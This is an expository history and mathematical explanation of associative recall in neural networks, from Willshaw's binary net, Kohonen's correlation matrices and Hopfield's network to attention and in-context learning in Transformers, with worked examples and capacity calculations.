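# Associative recall in neural networks, from the Willshaw and Hopfield memories to in-context learning in Transformers

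## What is associative recall?

Associative recall is the retrieval of a stored item from a cue linked to it, or from part of the item itself. For example, someone sees an acquaintance's face and remembers the name. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with the example of seeing a picture of a strawberry and remembering the taste. Since the 1960s researchers have built neural networks (simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) that recall in this way. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do something similar with text they have just processed. The older and newer systems share a good deal of mathematics. Working out how much they share, and whether the newer work drew on the older or arrived at it separately, takes both algebra and history.

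In text, associative recall can help predict the next word. If a passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again some lines later, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word, although nothing in English favours that name after "Mrs". The cue is "Mrs", the item is "Dursley", and the link is that "Dursley" came directly after "Mrs" earlier in the passage. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) ran a small Transformer on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book and found components at work that they named induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

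### Content and address

Associative recall, or recall by content, retrieves a stored item from knowledge of the item itself. Ordinary computer memory works by address. A program supplies the number of a location and the hardware returns whatever is stored there, so a number that is off by one returns something unrelated. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) gave the example of a stored reference, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole entry, and an ideal memory could retrieve it even from the misspelling "Vannier".

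Hopfield's example requires an auto-associative memory, which completes or corrects a stored pattern from a partial or noisy copy. His network, which settles step by step into a stored pattern, is the best-known memory of this type. Linking faces and names requires a hetero-associative memory, which returns one pattern when given a different pattern paired with it. "Mrs" and "Dursley" are also a hetero-associative pair.

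In computing terms, the key is the stored cue, the value is the content to be returned, and the query is the cue presented at recall. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this arrangement to a book, where the index helps a reader find a subject and the pages contain the substance but are hard to search. They argue for keeping keys separate from values because keys should be easy to tell apart, while values should preserve the content faithfully. If each key is identical to its value, the memory is auto-associative.

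### Storing pairs in a matrix

To store a face or a word, a network must represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that each give the activity of one unit. The dot product measures how well two vectors match. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors component by component and adding the results. For vectors of length one, the dot product is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

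The rule for forming connections goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when nerve cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, A becomes more effective at firing B. Modellers simplified this into a numerical rule. Each time a key and a value occur together, the connection from key unit $j$ to value unit $i$ changes in proportion to the product of the two units' activities, $v_i k_j$. This rule drops Hebb's condition that A helps to cause B's firing, and it allows negative activities, which real firing rates cannot have.

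Applied to every connection at once, the rule produces a grid of products, called the outer product of value and key and written $v k^{\top}$. Adding up the grids for $N$ pairs gives the outer-product memory:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Gershman and colleagues trace this form to the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen, who called it a correlation matrix memory; David Willshaw and two colleagues had described a version with all-or-nothing connections in 1969. To recall, one multiplies the matrix by the query $q$:

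$$Mq = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

The output is thus a sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. Psychologists have used the same equation to model how people learn lists of word pairs. In *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations (2022)*, the probe word retrieves a sum of the response words, each weighted by the probe's similarity to its cue.

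An example small enough to work by hand has two people, Ann and Ben, with two numbers for each face and two for each name. Ann's face is $k_A = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and her name is $v_A = (1,\ 1)$. Ben's face is $k_B = (0.8,\ -0.6)$ and his name is $v_B = (1,\ -1)$. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so they are orthogonal. The memory is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

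Every entry in the final matrix combines contributions from both Ann and Ben. Multiplying the matrix by Ann's face still gives exactly her name, since the top number is $1.4 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 1$ and the bottom number is $-0.2 \times 0.6 + 1.4 \times 0.8 = 1$. Multiplying it by Ben's face gives exactly his name, $(1,\ -1)$. A poor view of Ann, such as $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, gives $(1.24,\ 0.68)$, which doesn't match her name exactly but is much closer to it than to Ben's.

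Now let Ben look more like Ann, with $k_B = (1,\ 0)$. The dot product of the two faces rises to 0.6, and the matrix becomes

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ann's face now returns $(1.6,\ 0.4)$, which is her name plus 0.6 of Ben's. The unwanted part is crosstalk, error in recall caused by other items stored in the same connections. Here, keeping only the signs of the output would remove the error by turning $(1.6,\ 0.4)$ back into $(1,\ 1)$. If the matrix stored enough similar faces, some of the signs would be wrong too.

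Exact recall therefore depends on orthogonal keys of length one. If the keys are orthogonal but longer or shorter, the value comes back multiplied by the square of the key's length, as *Metalearning with Hebbian Fast Weights (2018)* notes. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors, a limit that *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers (2021)* applies to modern networks. The keys for Ann and Ben already take up both dimensions of their space, so the key for a third face would have to overlap with at least one of them.

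With random keys, the memory approaches the same limit more gradually. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* that with $N$ random pairs and keys of $d_k$ numbers, the squared size of the crosstalk is about $N/d_k$ times that of the correct answer. When there are as many pairs as key dimensions, the crosstalk is about as large as the correct answer.

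### Attention in a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name like "Dursley" takes several tokens, so recalling it means recalling the pieces in order. The network turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

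Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The layer adds their outputs to the vector already at each position. After the last layer, a language model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. All these steps use matrices of numbers called the trained weights. Training adjusts these weights on a very large body of text until the predictions are good, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

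An attention head has three trained matrices of its own. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ they produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In a language model, the head's output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(k_i \cdot q_t / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp\!\left(k_j \cdot q_t / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of components in each key, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and the sums run over the current token and everything before it. The weight $a_{t,i}$ says how much of value $i$ goes into the output. The division makes the weights at each position add up to 1, and the whole operation of exponentiating and normalising has the name softmax. The factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long random vectors tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would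 leave the softmax almost flat with respect to small changes in its inputs, which makes training difficult.

Like the recall equation for the matrix, this is a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match the query, but here the weights depend exponentially on the match. With Ann's face as the query, softmax attention gives her name a weight of 0.57 and her lookalike Ben's 0.43, a worse separation than the matrix's 1 to 0.6. If the query is ten times longer, the weights become 0.94 and 0.06 and the output is $(1,\ 0.89)$, nearly her name. With the longer query, the matrix returns $(16,\ 4)$, the same mixture as before at ten times the size. The trained matrices set the lengths of queries and keys, so training can adjust how strongly a head favors the best match to suit the task.

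A head computes the key and the value at each position from the same vector. In "Mrs Dursley", a key made only from "Dursley" would not match a query made from "Mrs", so something must first carry information about the earlier "Mrs" forward one position.

### Three places to keep an association

A network can store the link between a cue and an item in its trained weights, in a state it updates as it processes the text, or in a list of past tokens. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) describes all three in the same notation.

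The trained weights, also called slow weights, store what the model learned in training. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. A model can learn this pair from its training text and predict it even if the pair hasn't appeared in the current passage. Zhong and colleagues contrast a celebrity's name, which the feed-forward weights can supply, with the name of a person newly introduced in the text, which attention has to supply. The Dursleys probably already appear in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. An invented surname is a better test of recall from the passage, because no training text could have linked it to "Mrs".

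The rewritten state is an outer-product memory that starts empty with each new text. As each token arrives, the network adds another pair to it:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

(Irie and colleagues first pass the keys and queries through a fixed function, omitted here.) The entries of $W_t$ are fast weights, connection strengths that the network updates as it reads a sequence. The slow weights produce the keys and values that the network writes to the matrix. Reading $W_t$ with a query gives linear attention, which is attention without the exponential weighting.

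A standard Transformer keeps every past key and value in a list, the key-value cache, rather than adding them together in this way. It computes the softmax over the whole list for each new token and discards the list when the job is finished.

A list of keys and values allows more precise recall than a matrix, but it needs more memory and computation on long texts. In the original Transformer, each head used keys and values of 64 numbers. A matrix for vectors of that size has 4,096 entries however long the text is, whereas the list grows by 128 numbers per token and becomes larger than the matrix at the 33rd token. Each new token must also be compared with every key in the list, so the total computation rises with the square of the text's length, while the matrix needs the same amount at every step. The list is more precise because it keeps the pairs separate and softmax can pick one out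 cleanly, whereas the matrix has crosstalk. However, Irie and colleagues point out that some fast-weight networks can keep track of a changing state in ways that softmax attention cannot.

### In-context learning

A model needs no training to pick something up from the list or the rewritten state. In-context learning is improvement on a task from material in the input, with no change to the trained weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, used the term more narrowly, to mean giving the model worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and then a new case to complete. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used it more broadly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They compared the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is a penalty that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A lower loss at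 the later token means that the model is using the earlier text.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest definition of in-context learning, which includes any sequence task where the context non-trivially reduces the loss. Its minimal case is a network that must reproduce a piece of information after a delay. A network trained on this task can reproduce vectors that never appeared in training, even though the task hardly looks like learning.

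Getting "Dursley" from "Mrs" is in-context learning by the broader standards, and it is also clearly associative recall. Translation from examples is harder to classify. Lampinen and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye". The examples can show that the task is translation into French, but the answer is not in the prompt and has to come from the trained weights, so a lookup among past tokens cannot fully explain it.

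Three questions are central to the history of these systems. The first is what a network stores and where, since a "Mrs"–"Dursley" pair takes a different physical form in a matrix, a list and a set of trained weights. The second is how much a network can store before crosstalk or the resources required make recall fail. The third is how the network matches a query to what it has stored, whether by a dot product, a threshold, an exponential, or repeated steps towards a stable pattern.

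## How did the first matrix memories work?

The first matrix memories were designs for hardware. In 1961 the German engineer Karl Steinbuch published one called the Lernmatrix, or learning matrix. It has two sets of wires. Wires in the first set stand for characteristics, such as whether a particular spot on a page is dark, and wires in the second set stand for meanings, such as the letter A. Every characteristic wire crosses every meaning wire at a junction. To teach the matrix an A, an operator activates the wires for the characteristics of an A together with the wire for that letter, which strengthens the junctions where active wires cross. When the same characteristics arrive later on their own, the wire for A receives the most current.

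A machine from 1969 survives at ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. According to ZKM's page *Lernmatrix*, it has two modules. The first uses photocells to read the five vowels in capitals and small letters. The second holds 200 relays (electrically operated switches), which change position during a learning phase to record which features belong to which letter. In recall mode, the machine can recognise a letter whose shape differs somewhat from the one it learned. In this report's terms, the shape is the key and the letter is the value.

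### A substitute for the hologram

At Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, his doctoral student David Willshaw, and Peter Buneman arrived at a similar grid by starting from the hologram, a photographic record of the interference pattern between two beams of laser light. Shining either beam through the developed plate makes the other reappear, so each can act as a cue for the other. Every part of the plate receives light from every part of the recorded object, so a damaged plate still gives a picture of the whole. In principle, one plate can store several pairs of beams.

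These properties appealed to people who studied the brain. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) describes how the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes and then removed parts of their brains. Their performance afterwards depended on how much tissue he took, not on where he took it from. A memory spread over the whole tissue, like an image over a holographic plate, would explain this result.

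But the hologram had two weaknesses as a model of the brain, as Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins pointed out in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969). The brain would have to split incoming signals into their component frequencies very accurately, and its recall would be very noisy. Willshaw quantified the noise for the holophone, Longuet-Higgins's version of the hologram for signals in time. Its signal-to-noise ratio is roughly the length of the cue divided by the total length of everything stored. This is always below 1, but good recall needs a ratio well above 1.

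Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, had observed that any system able to compute correlations between patterns could imitate a hologram. The Edinburgh group built such a system from a lamp, a lens and some black cards. Light passes through pinholes in card A and then card B, and the operator punches a hole wherever it makes a spot on a third card. If A has two holes and B has three, the third card gets six. To recall A, the operator shines light back through the third card and B, which produces 18 rays. Three rays meet at each of the two places where A had holes. The other twelve land elsewhere and make fainter spots, unless some of them coincide. A detector that responds only to spots as bright as three rays therefore recovers A exactly. A hologram has no such threshold, so noise remains in the image it recalls.

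The pinhole device records only the offset between a hole in A and a hole in B, so it can recall a shifted copy of A from a shifted copy of B. But many pairs of holes share each spot, and Francis Crick pointed out to the group that this would be awkward to build from nerve cells. The group therefore gave every pair of positions its own storage location. With $N$ positions on each card, this makes $N^2$ locations instead of $N$, so the memory can hold far more, but it no longer recognises shifted patterns.

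P. J. van Heerden, a physicist at Polaroid who had compared holograms with memory in 1963, objected to this loss. He wrote in *Nature* that people recognise a face at any distance and from many angles, but the new network could not handle images that were displaced, resized or slightly distorted. The Edinburgh group replied that neither model could explain such flexibility. They defended the network on physiological grounds, because thresholds and modifiable connections were known to exist in parts of the nervous system, whereas nobody had found the steady source of waves that a hologram requires.

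### The associative net

The new memory, which the group called the associative net, is a grid of $N$ key lines crossing $N$ value lines, with an on/off switch, initially off, at each crossing. A pattern is a set of $M$ active lines out of $N$. Storing a pair activates the lines of its key and value and turns on the switch wherever two active lines cross. A switch that is already on stays on. The result is the outer-product memory of the previous section with every entry above 1 reduced to 1.

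To recall a value, one activates only the $M$ lines of its key. Each sends a pulse through its "on" switches to the value lines. A value line fires if it receives $M$ pulses, one from every active key line. The lines of the correct value always fire, because storing the pair turned on every switch between them and the key's lines.

Willshaw and colleagues illustrated the net with eight lines each way, three active lines per pattern and four stored pairs:

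| Key lines | Stored value lines | Value lines that fire at recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

After storing the four pairs, the matrix has 32 of its 64 switches on. Three of the keys recall their values perfectly, but the first key also makes value line 3 fire, because the third pair had turned on the switch joining that line to key line 2, and the fourth pair had turned on the switches joining it to key lines 1 and 3. This crosstalk makes a whole false line fire, whereas crosstalk in the graded matrix made a number slightly wrong.

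The threshold is essential, and it makes recall in Willshaw's net closer to a logical AND than an OR. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, writes the recall step as an OR, so that a single pulse would be enough to fire a value line. In the example above, the key 2, 5, 8 would then fire seven of the eight value lines, when only three are correct. Storage does work as an OR, since a switch is on if any pair turned it on.

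### How much the net can hold

Suppose that every key and every value is a random choice of $M$ lines. When the net stores one pair, the chance that a given switch lies where two active lines cross is $M^2/N^2$. After $R$ pairs, the chance that the switch is still off is about $\exp(-RM^2/N^2)$. If $p$ is the fraction of switches that are on, then

$$1 - p = e^{-RM^2/N^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = -\frac{N^2}{M^2}\,\ln(1-p).$$

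A value line that should stay silent fires only if all $M$ of the switches joining it to the active key lines happen to be on, which has probability $p^M$. There are nearly $N$ such lines, so each recall produces about $Np^M$ false ones. Willshaw took the net to be full when this number reaches one:

$$N p^M = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M = \frac{\ln N}{-\ln p}.$$

The remaining step is to count bits. Picking out $M$ lines from $N$ takes roughly $M \log_2 N$ bits when $M$ is much smaller than $N$, so the $R$ stored values amount to $RM\log_2 N$ bits. Substituting the two equations above gives

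$$\text{bits stored} = \frac{N^2 \,\ln p\,\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}.$$

This expression is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$ and is greatest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $N^2 \ln 2$, or 0.69 bits per switch. With fewer switches on, much of the grid is unused. With more on, $M$ has to rise to prevent false lines, and each pair then uses many more crossings. An on/off switch can hold at most one bit, so a memory that shares every switch among many pairs comes within about 30 per cent of the capacity of a store that keeps each item separately.

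Willshaw noted that in 1954 Calvin Mooers had analysed a filing system in which each document has a punched card and a random set of holes represents each descriptor of the document. Mooers found that the cards work best with half the sites punched, when each site carries the same $\ln 2$ bits.

For a net with 1,024 lines each way, half the switches on and $M = \log_2 1024 = 10$, the first equation gives

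$$R = \frac{1024^2}{10^2}\times 0.693 \approx 7{,}270 \text{ pairs},$$

with one false line expected per recall, since $1024 \times 2^{-10} = 1$. That is about seven pairs for every key line, although a space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 orthogonal keys. The net can go past that number because its keys do not have to be orthogonal. Two random keys of ten lines have on average only a tenth of a line in common, and the threshold removes the effect of most small overlaps.

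The limit of 0.69 bits per switch applies to very large nets. In a net of 1,024 lines, a value with ten active lines holds about 78 bits, not the 100 that the approximation gives, and some information is needed to identify which of the recalled lines is false. Willshaw's more exact formula gives such a net a capacity of about 0.53 bits per switch, or 76 per cent of the limit. The derivation also assumes that every pattern has exactly $M$ active lines. Willshaw found that if this number varies at random from pattern to pattern, even an infinitely large net stores only 0.53 bits per switch.

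Errors increase quickly past the limit. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated the pinhole device, which obeys the same mathematics, with 256 points and five holes per pattern. Recall was perfect with three stored pairs, but the average number of false points rose to 0.25 with four pairs, 1.4 with five, 3.3 with six and 7 with seven. Gradually forgetting old pairs could address this, and Willshaw tried turning off switches at random as new pairs were added. In a simulated net of 64 lines run near its capacity, a new pair survived an average of only 2.5 further additions.

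### Damage and faulty cues

Lashley's rats had made resistance to damage one of the main attractions of a distributed memory, so Willshaw calculated what it would cost. He used a net with a million lines each way, which he thought a plausible size for a piece of nervous tissue, and chose the best values of $M$ and $p$ for each condition:

| Condition | Active lines per pattern | Switches on | Pairs stored | Bits per switch |
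|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact net, perfect cues | 17 | 45% | 2 billion | 0.55 |
| A tenth of the "on" switches lost | 31 | 30% | 370 million | 0.18 |
| Half of the "on" switches lost | 84 | 24% | 39 million | 0.04 |
| Cue lacks a tenth of its lines; a tenth of its active lines are wrong | 17 | 30% | 1.2 billion | 0.32 |
| Cue lacks half of its lines; a tenth of its active lines are wrong | 31 | 30% | 360 million | 0.17 |
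| Cue lacks a tenth of its lines; half of its active lines are wrong | 18 | 12% | 400 million | 0.11 |

(The percentages of switches on are those before any damage.)

The net can still work after losing half its stored connections, but only if it holds about 2 per cent of what it could hold undamaged. Damage reduces capacity sharply because it affects the value lines unevenly. One correct line may lose two connections and another six, so the threshold must be low enough to include the lines that lost the most. With a tenth of the connections gone, the best threshold is about 23 pulses out of 31.

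A cue that only lacks some lines does less harm. Each correct value line still receives one pulse from every remaining key line, so the threshold can equal the number of active key lines without losing any correct value lines. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins had stated in 1970 that an incomplete cue was equivalent to a damaged net, but Willshaw corrected this in the thesis. Wrong lines in the cue do more harm than missing ones, as the last two rows show. These figures assume that the threshold equals the number of correct lines in the cue, and Willshaw did not say how a real network would find that number.

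### The cerebellum as an associative net

The net's parts map easily onto parts of nerve cells. The key lines correspond to axons, the fibres that carry signals out of a cell, and the value lines to dendrites, the branches that receive them. The switches correspond to synapses, the junctions between the two. David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, published slightly before the Edinburgh paper, assigns these roles to particular cells.

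The cerebellum's output comes from Purkinje cells, and in Marr's theory each of them starts an elementary movement. Each cell receives input from a single climbing fibre, which can make it fire unaided, and from some 200,000 thin parallel fibres, which carry information about the current context, such as the position of the limbs. While an animal is learning an action, the climbing fibre fires the cell at the right moment, and the synapses from the parallel fibres active at that moment become effective. Later the context alone fires the cell. In Willshaw's terms, the parallel fibres are the key lines, each Purkinje cell is one value line, and the climbing fibre supplies the value during storage.

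Marr also proposed answers to two questions that the abstract net leaves open, namely where suitable keys come from and how the threshold follows the size of the cue. He suggested that a layer of granule cells recodes the incoming signals before they reach the parallel fibres, while Golgi cells control how many fibres are active at once. He proposed that the stellate cells adjust the threshold, since they sample the activity of the parallel fibres. He calculated that with at least 500 parallel fibres active, a Purkinje cell could learn about 200 contexts and respond wrongly no more than one time in a hundred. Marr treated each Purkinje cell separately, so he had no counterpart to Willshaw's figure for the efficiency of the whole net.

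The theory depended on the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells being able to change, which had not been tested when Willshaw wrote. Experiments in the 1980s showed that they do change, although the best-established change was a weakening, not the strengthening Marr had supposed.

### Graded weights

In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, James Anderson in the United States and Kaoru Nakano in Japan independently published memories that used graded connections instead of switches. Nakano's memory, the Associatron, was auto-associative. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) presented Kohonen's memory as a replacement for Steinbuch's matrix and also cited the Edinburgh papers. Kohonen's memory is the plain outer-product memory described in the previous section. Its connections can change with every new pair, whereas switches in the Willshaw net stay on permanently once they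 are turned on.

A full matrix becomes enormous when keys and values are long, so Kohonen analysed networks in which most connections were missing and the rest were placed at random. For a single stored pair, with key signals of $+1$ or $-1$, the random error in a recalled value relative to its size is about $\sqrt{n/s}$, where $n$ is the number of value units and $s$ the number of connections. Keeping the error to 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 connections per value unit, however long the key is. In a simulation, he stored two pictures in an auto-associative network of 140 units with 4,000 random connections, compared with 19,600 in a full matrix. Given part of either picture, the network recalled most of the rest.

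Kohonen converted the outputs of that simulation to black and white with a cut-off, but the memory itself has no threshold. Recall is therefore exact only for orthogonal keys, and lookalikes such as Ann and Ben cause crosstalk.

There is a remedy that keeps the recall step linear. Instead of adding up outer products, one can look for the matrix $W$ that comes closest to turning every key into its value. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, the best choice is

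$$W = V K^{+},$$

where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to matrices that need not be square. Poggio gives this formula from a paper he published in 1975, which went on to add products of several key components at a time. For Ann and the lookalike Ben, $K$ is square and the pseudoinverse is just the inverse:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

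Ann's face, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, now returns exactly $(1,\ 1)$, and Ben's, $(1,\ 0)$, returns exactly $(1,\ -1)$. If the keys are orthogonal and of length one, the formula reduces to the sum of outer products. Otherwise, each connection depends on all the keys together, so it can no longer be set using only the activity of the two units it joins. The number of dimensions still limits storage, because exact recall of arbitrary values requires that no key be a weighted sum of the others, and at most $d$ keys in $d$ dimensions can meet that condition.

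### Why sparse patterns matter

Willshaw had already worked out the capacity of a graded memory of this type, with a threshold at the output and dense patterns whose components are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. With 1,000 input lines and 1,000 output lines, and one wrong component allowed per recall, it stores about 110 pairs. Each connection has to hold a number rather than a single bit. When this is counted, the memory uses 1.6 per cent of its storage space, or 0.4 per cent with a million lines.

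Willshaw's net differs from the graded memory in its patterns as well as its switches, and most of its advantage comes from using sparse patterns, in which only a small fraction of the lines are active. With dense patterns, the switches do no better than graded weights. If half of the 1,024 lines are active in every pattern, each new pair turns on a quarter of the switches that are still off, and the same calculation that gave 7,270 pairs gives about 15. That is roughly 0.015 bits per switch, close to the graded memory's figure.

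In a fuller mathematical analysis of the binary matrix in 1980, Günther Palm proved that its capacity in bits can grow in proportion to the number of switches, up to a limit of $\ln 2$ bits per switch. This requires the number of active lines to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the total, so the patterns must become sparser as the matrix gets larger. Doubling the number of lines from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the best $M$ only from 10 to 11. Ordinary inputs are rarely this sparse, so something has to convert them into sparse patterns. In Marr's model, the granule cells did this, whereas Willshaw assumed that suitable patterns were available.

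### Feeding the output back

Willshaw also used the net as an auto-associative memory, repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next cue until it settled. He tested this on a net of 64 lines that stored 20 patterns, each with 12 active lines, using half of each pattern as the cue. The net recovered 14 of the 20 patterns perfectly with feedback and 9 without it. The total number of wrong lines hardly changed, at 16 with feedback and 17 without, because feedback made some of the imperfect recalls worse.

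## What did Hopfield's network add?

When Willshaw fed the output of an auto-associative net back in as the next cue, the number of wrong lines hardly changed. Hopfield's 1982 network works entirely by feedback, and he proved that it always reaches a stable state. Its storage rule was the familiar outer product, and Shun'ichi Amari and William Little had published related networks in the 1970s. Hopfield's contribution was to treat recall as a physical process, like a particle that moves with friction in a well with two minima and stops at the bottom of one. Each stored pattern corresponds to a minimum, and the cue corresponds to the particle's starting point on the slope above it.

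### A network that settles

The network has $N$ units, each in one of two states. Hopfield wrote the states as 0 and 1, but the algebra is simpler with $-1$ and $+1$. To store $n$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^n$, each a list of $N$ such values, one sets the connections to

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad W_{ii} = 0.$$

Hopfield's network is an outer-product memory that uses every pattern as both key and value, except that no unit connects to itself. Its weight matrix is symmetric, so the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is as strong as the one from $j$ to $i$.

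Recall starts with the units in the state $s$ given by the cue. They then update one at a time, in random order. Unit $i$ adds up its input, $h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}s_j$, and becomes $+1$ if the sum is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the unit stays as it is.

To show that this process stops, Hopfield assigned an energy to every state:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

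Suppose that unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$ while the others keep still. Only the terms that contain $s_i$ change. Each appears twice, because the matrix is symmetric, and this cancels the factor of one half:

$$\Delta E = -\,\Delta s_i\, h_i$$

A unit changes only in the direction of its input, so $\Delta s_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign and every change lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy cannot keep falling, and eventually the units stop changing.

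The proof requires the units to update one at a time. If two units with a positive connection between them start in opposite states and update simultaneously, each copies the other and they swap states forever. If one updates first, it copies the other, and neither changes again.

Substituting the storage rule into the energy gives

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} (\xi^{\mu}\cdot s)^2 + \frac{nN}{2},$$

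so the energy depends only on the dot products between the current state and the stored patterns. A close match with one pattern makes one square very large and the energy low. (Later designs, called dense associative memories, replace the square with a steeper function.)

For example, let eight units store the patterns $A = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-)$ and $B = (+,+,-,-,+,+,-,-)$, which are orthogonal. State $A$ has energy $-\frac{1}{2}(8^2 + 0^2) + 8 = -24$. Reversing its first unit changes the state's dot products with $A$ and $B$ to 6 and $-2$ and raises the energy to $-12$. The input to that unit is $+6$, so it flips back at its next update, and the energy returns to $-24$.

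Physicists already knew this formula from the Ising model of magnetism, in which each unit is an atom that points up or down. When the connections have random signs, the magnet is a spin glass, which has many stable states. Hopfield's storage rule puts chosen patterns among those states.

The proof requires equal connections in both directions, which real nerve cells don't usually have, so Hopfield also tried networks without this symmetry. With random connections among 30 units, most runs still ended in a stable state, though a few cycled or wandered within a small region. When he stored patterns using only one direction of each connection, recall became less accurate, but the network still had stable states.

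### A mixed cue

Hopfield used a mixed stimulus to contrast his network with the linear memories of the 1970s. Suppose a linear memory is trained to map stimulus $S_1$ to output $O_1$ and $S_2$ to $O_2$. Given $0.6\,S_1 + 0.4\,S_2$, it returns $0.6\,O_1 + 0.4\,O_2$, which is generally meaningless. For the same input, Hopfield's network returns $O_1$ alone with high probability.

Each unit has only two states, so a cue can mix two stored patterns by copying the first at 60 per cent of the units where they differ and the second at the other 40 per cent. If the patterns are random, the cue's dot products with them are $0.6N$ and $0.4N$. At each unit where the patterns differ, their contributions have opposite signs, which leaves a margin of $0.2N$ in favour of the first. With 100 units that margin is 20, while the crosstalk from three other stored patterns is typically about 17, so a single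 pass through a threshold would get about one in eight of these units wrong. With repeated updates, each unit that switches to the first pattern increases that pattern's margin at all the others.

The outcome still involves chance, because the units update in random order. Hopfield described the response to an ambiguous cue as a statistical choice among the memories that the cue most resembles. The basic network also has to settle into some state even if the cue resembles nothing it has stored. He suggested raising the thresholds of the 0/1 units so that the network would settle with every unit at 0 when given an unfamiliar cue.

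Similar memories can merge. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them more alike than random patterns, which differ at about 50 units. When the two differed at 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20, there were usually still two separate stable states, but they no longer exactly matched the stored patterns. At 10, the two stable states often merged.

### Simulations and false memories

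Hopfield first tested whether the network stayed in a stored random pattern when it started there. With 100 units and five patterns, it almost always did. With 15 patterns, about half led to a stable state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to states quite unlike the original. He concluded that a network of $N$ units can store about $0.15N$ patterns before recall errors become severe.

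Hopfield tested recall from damaged cues with 30 units and five patterns. If the cue differed from the nearest memory at no more than five units, the network reached that memory more than 90 per cent of the time. With 12 units different, it did so 20 per cent of the time.

He also started the 30-unit network from random states. About 85 per cent of these runs ended in a stored memory, 5 per cent ended very near one, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The 85 per cent includes runs that ended in the mirror image of a memory, in which every unit has the opposite value. Reversing all the units leaves the energy unchanged, so five stored patterns and their mirror images make ten stable states. About 20 times as many runs ended in the most common of these states as in the least common.

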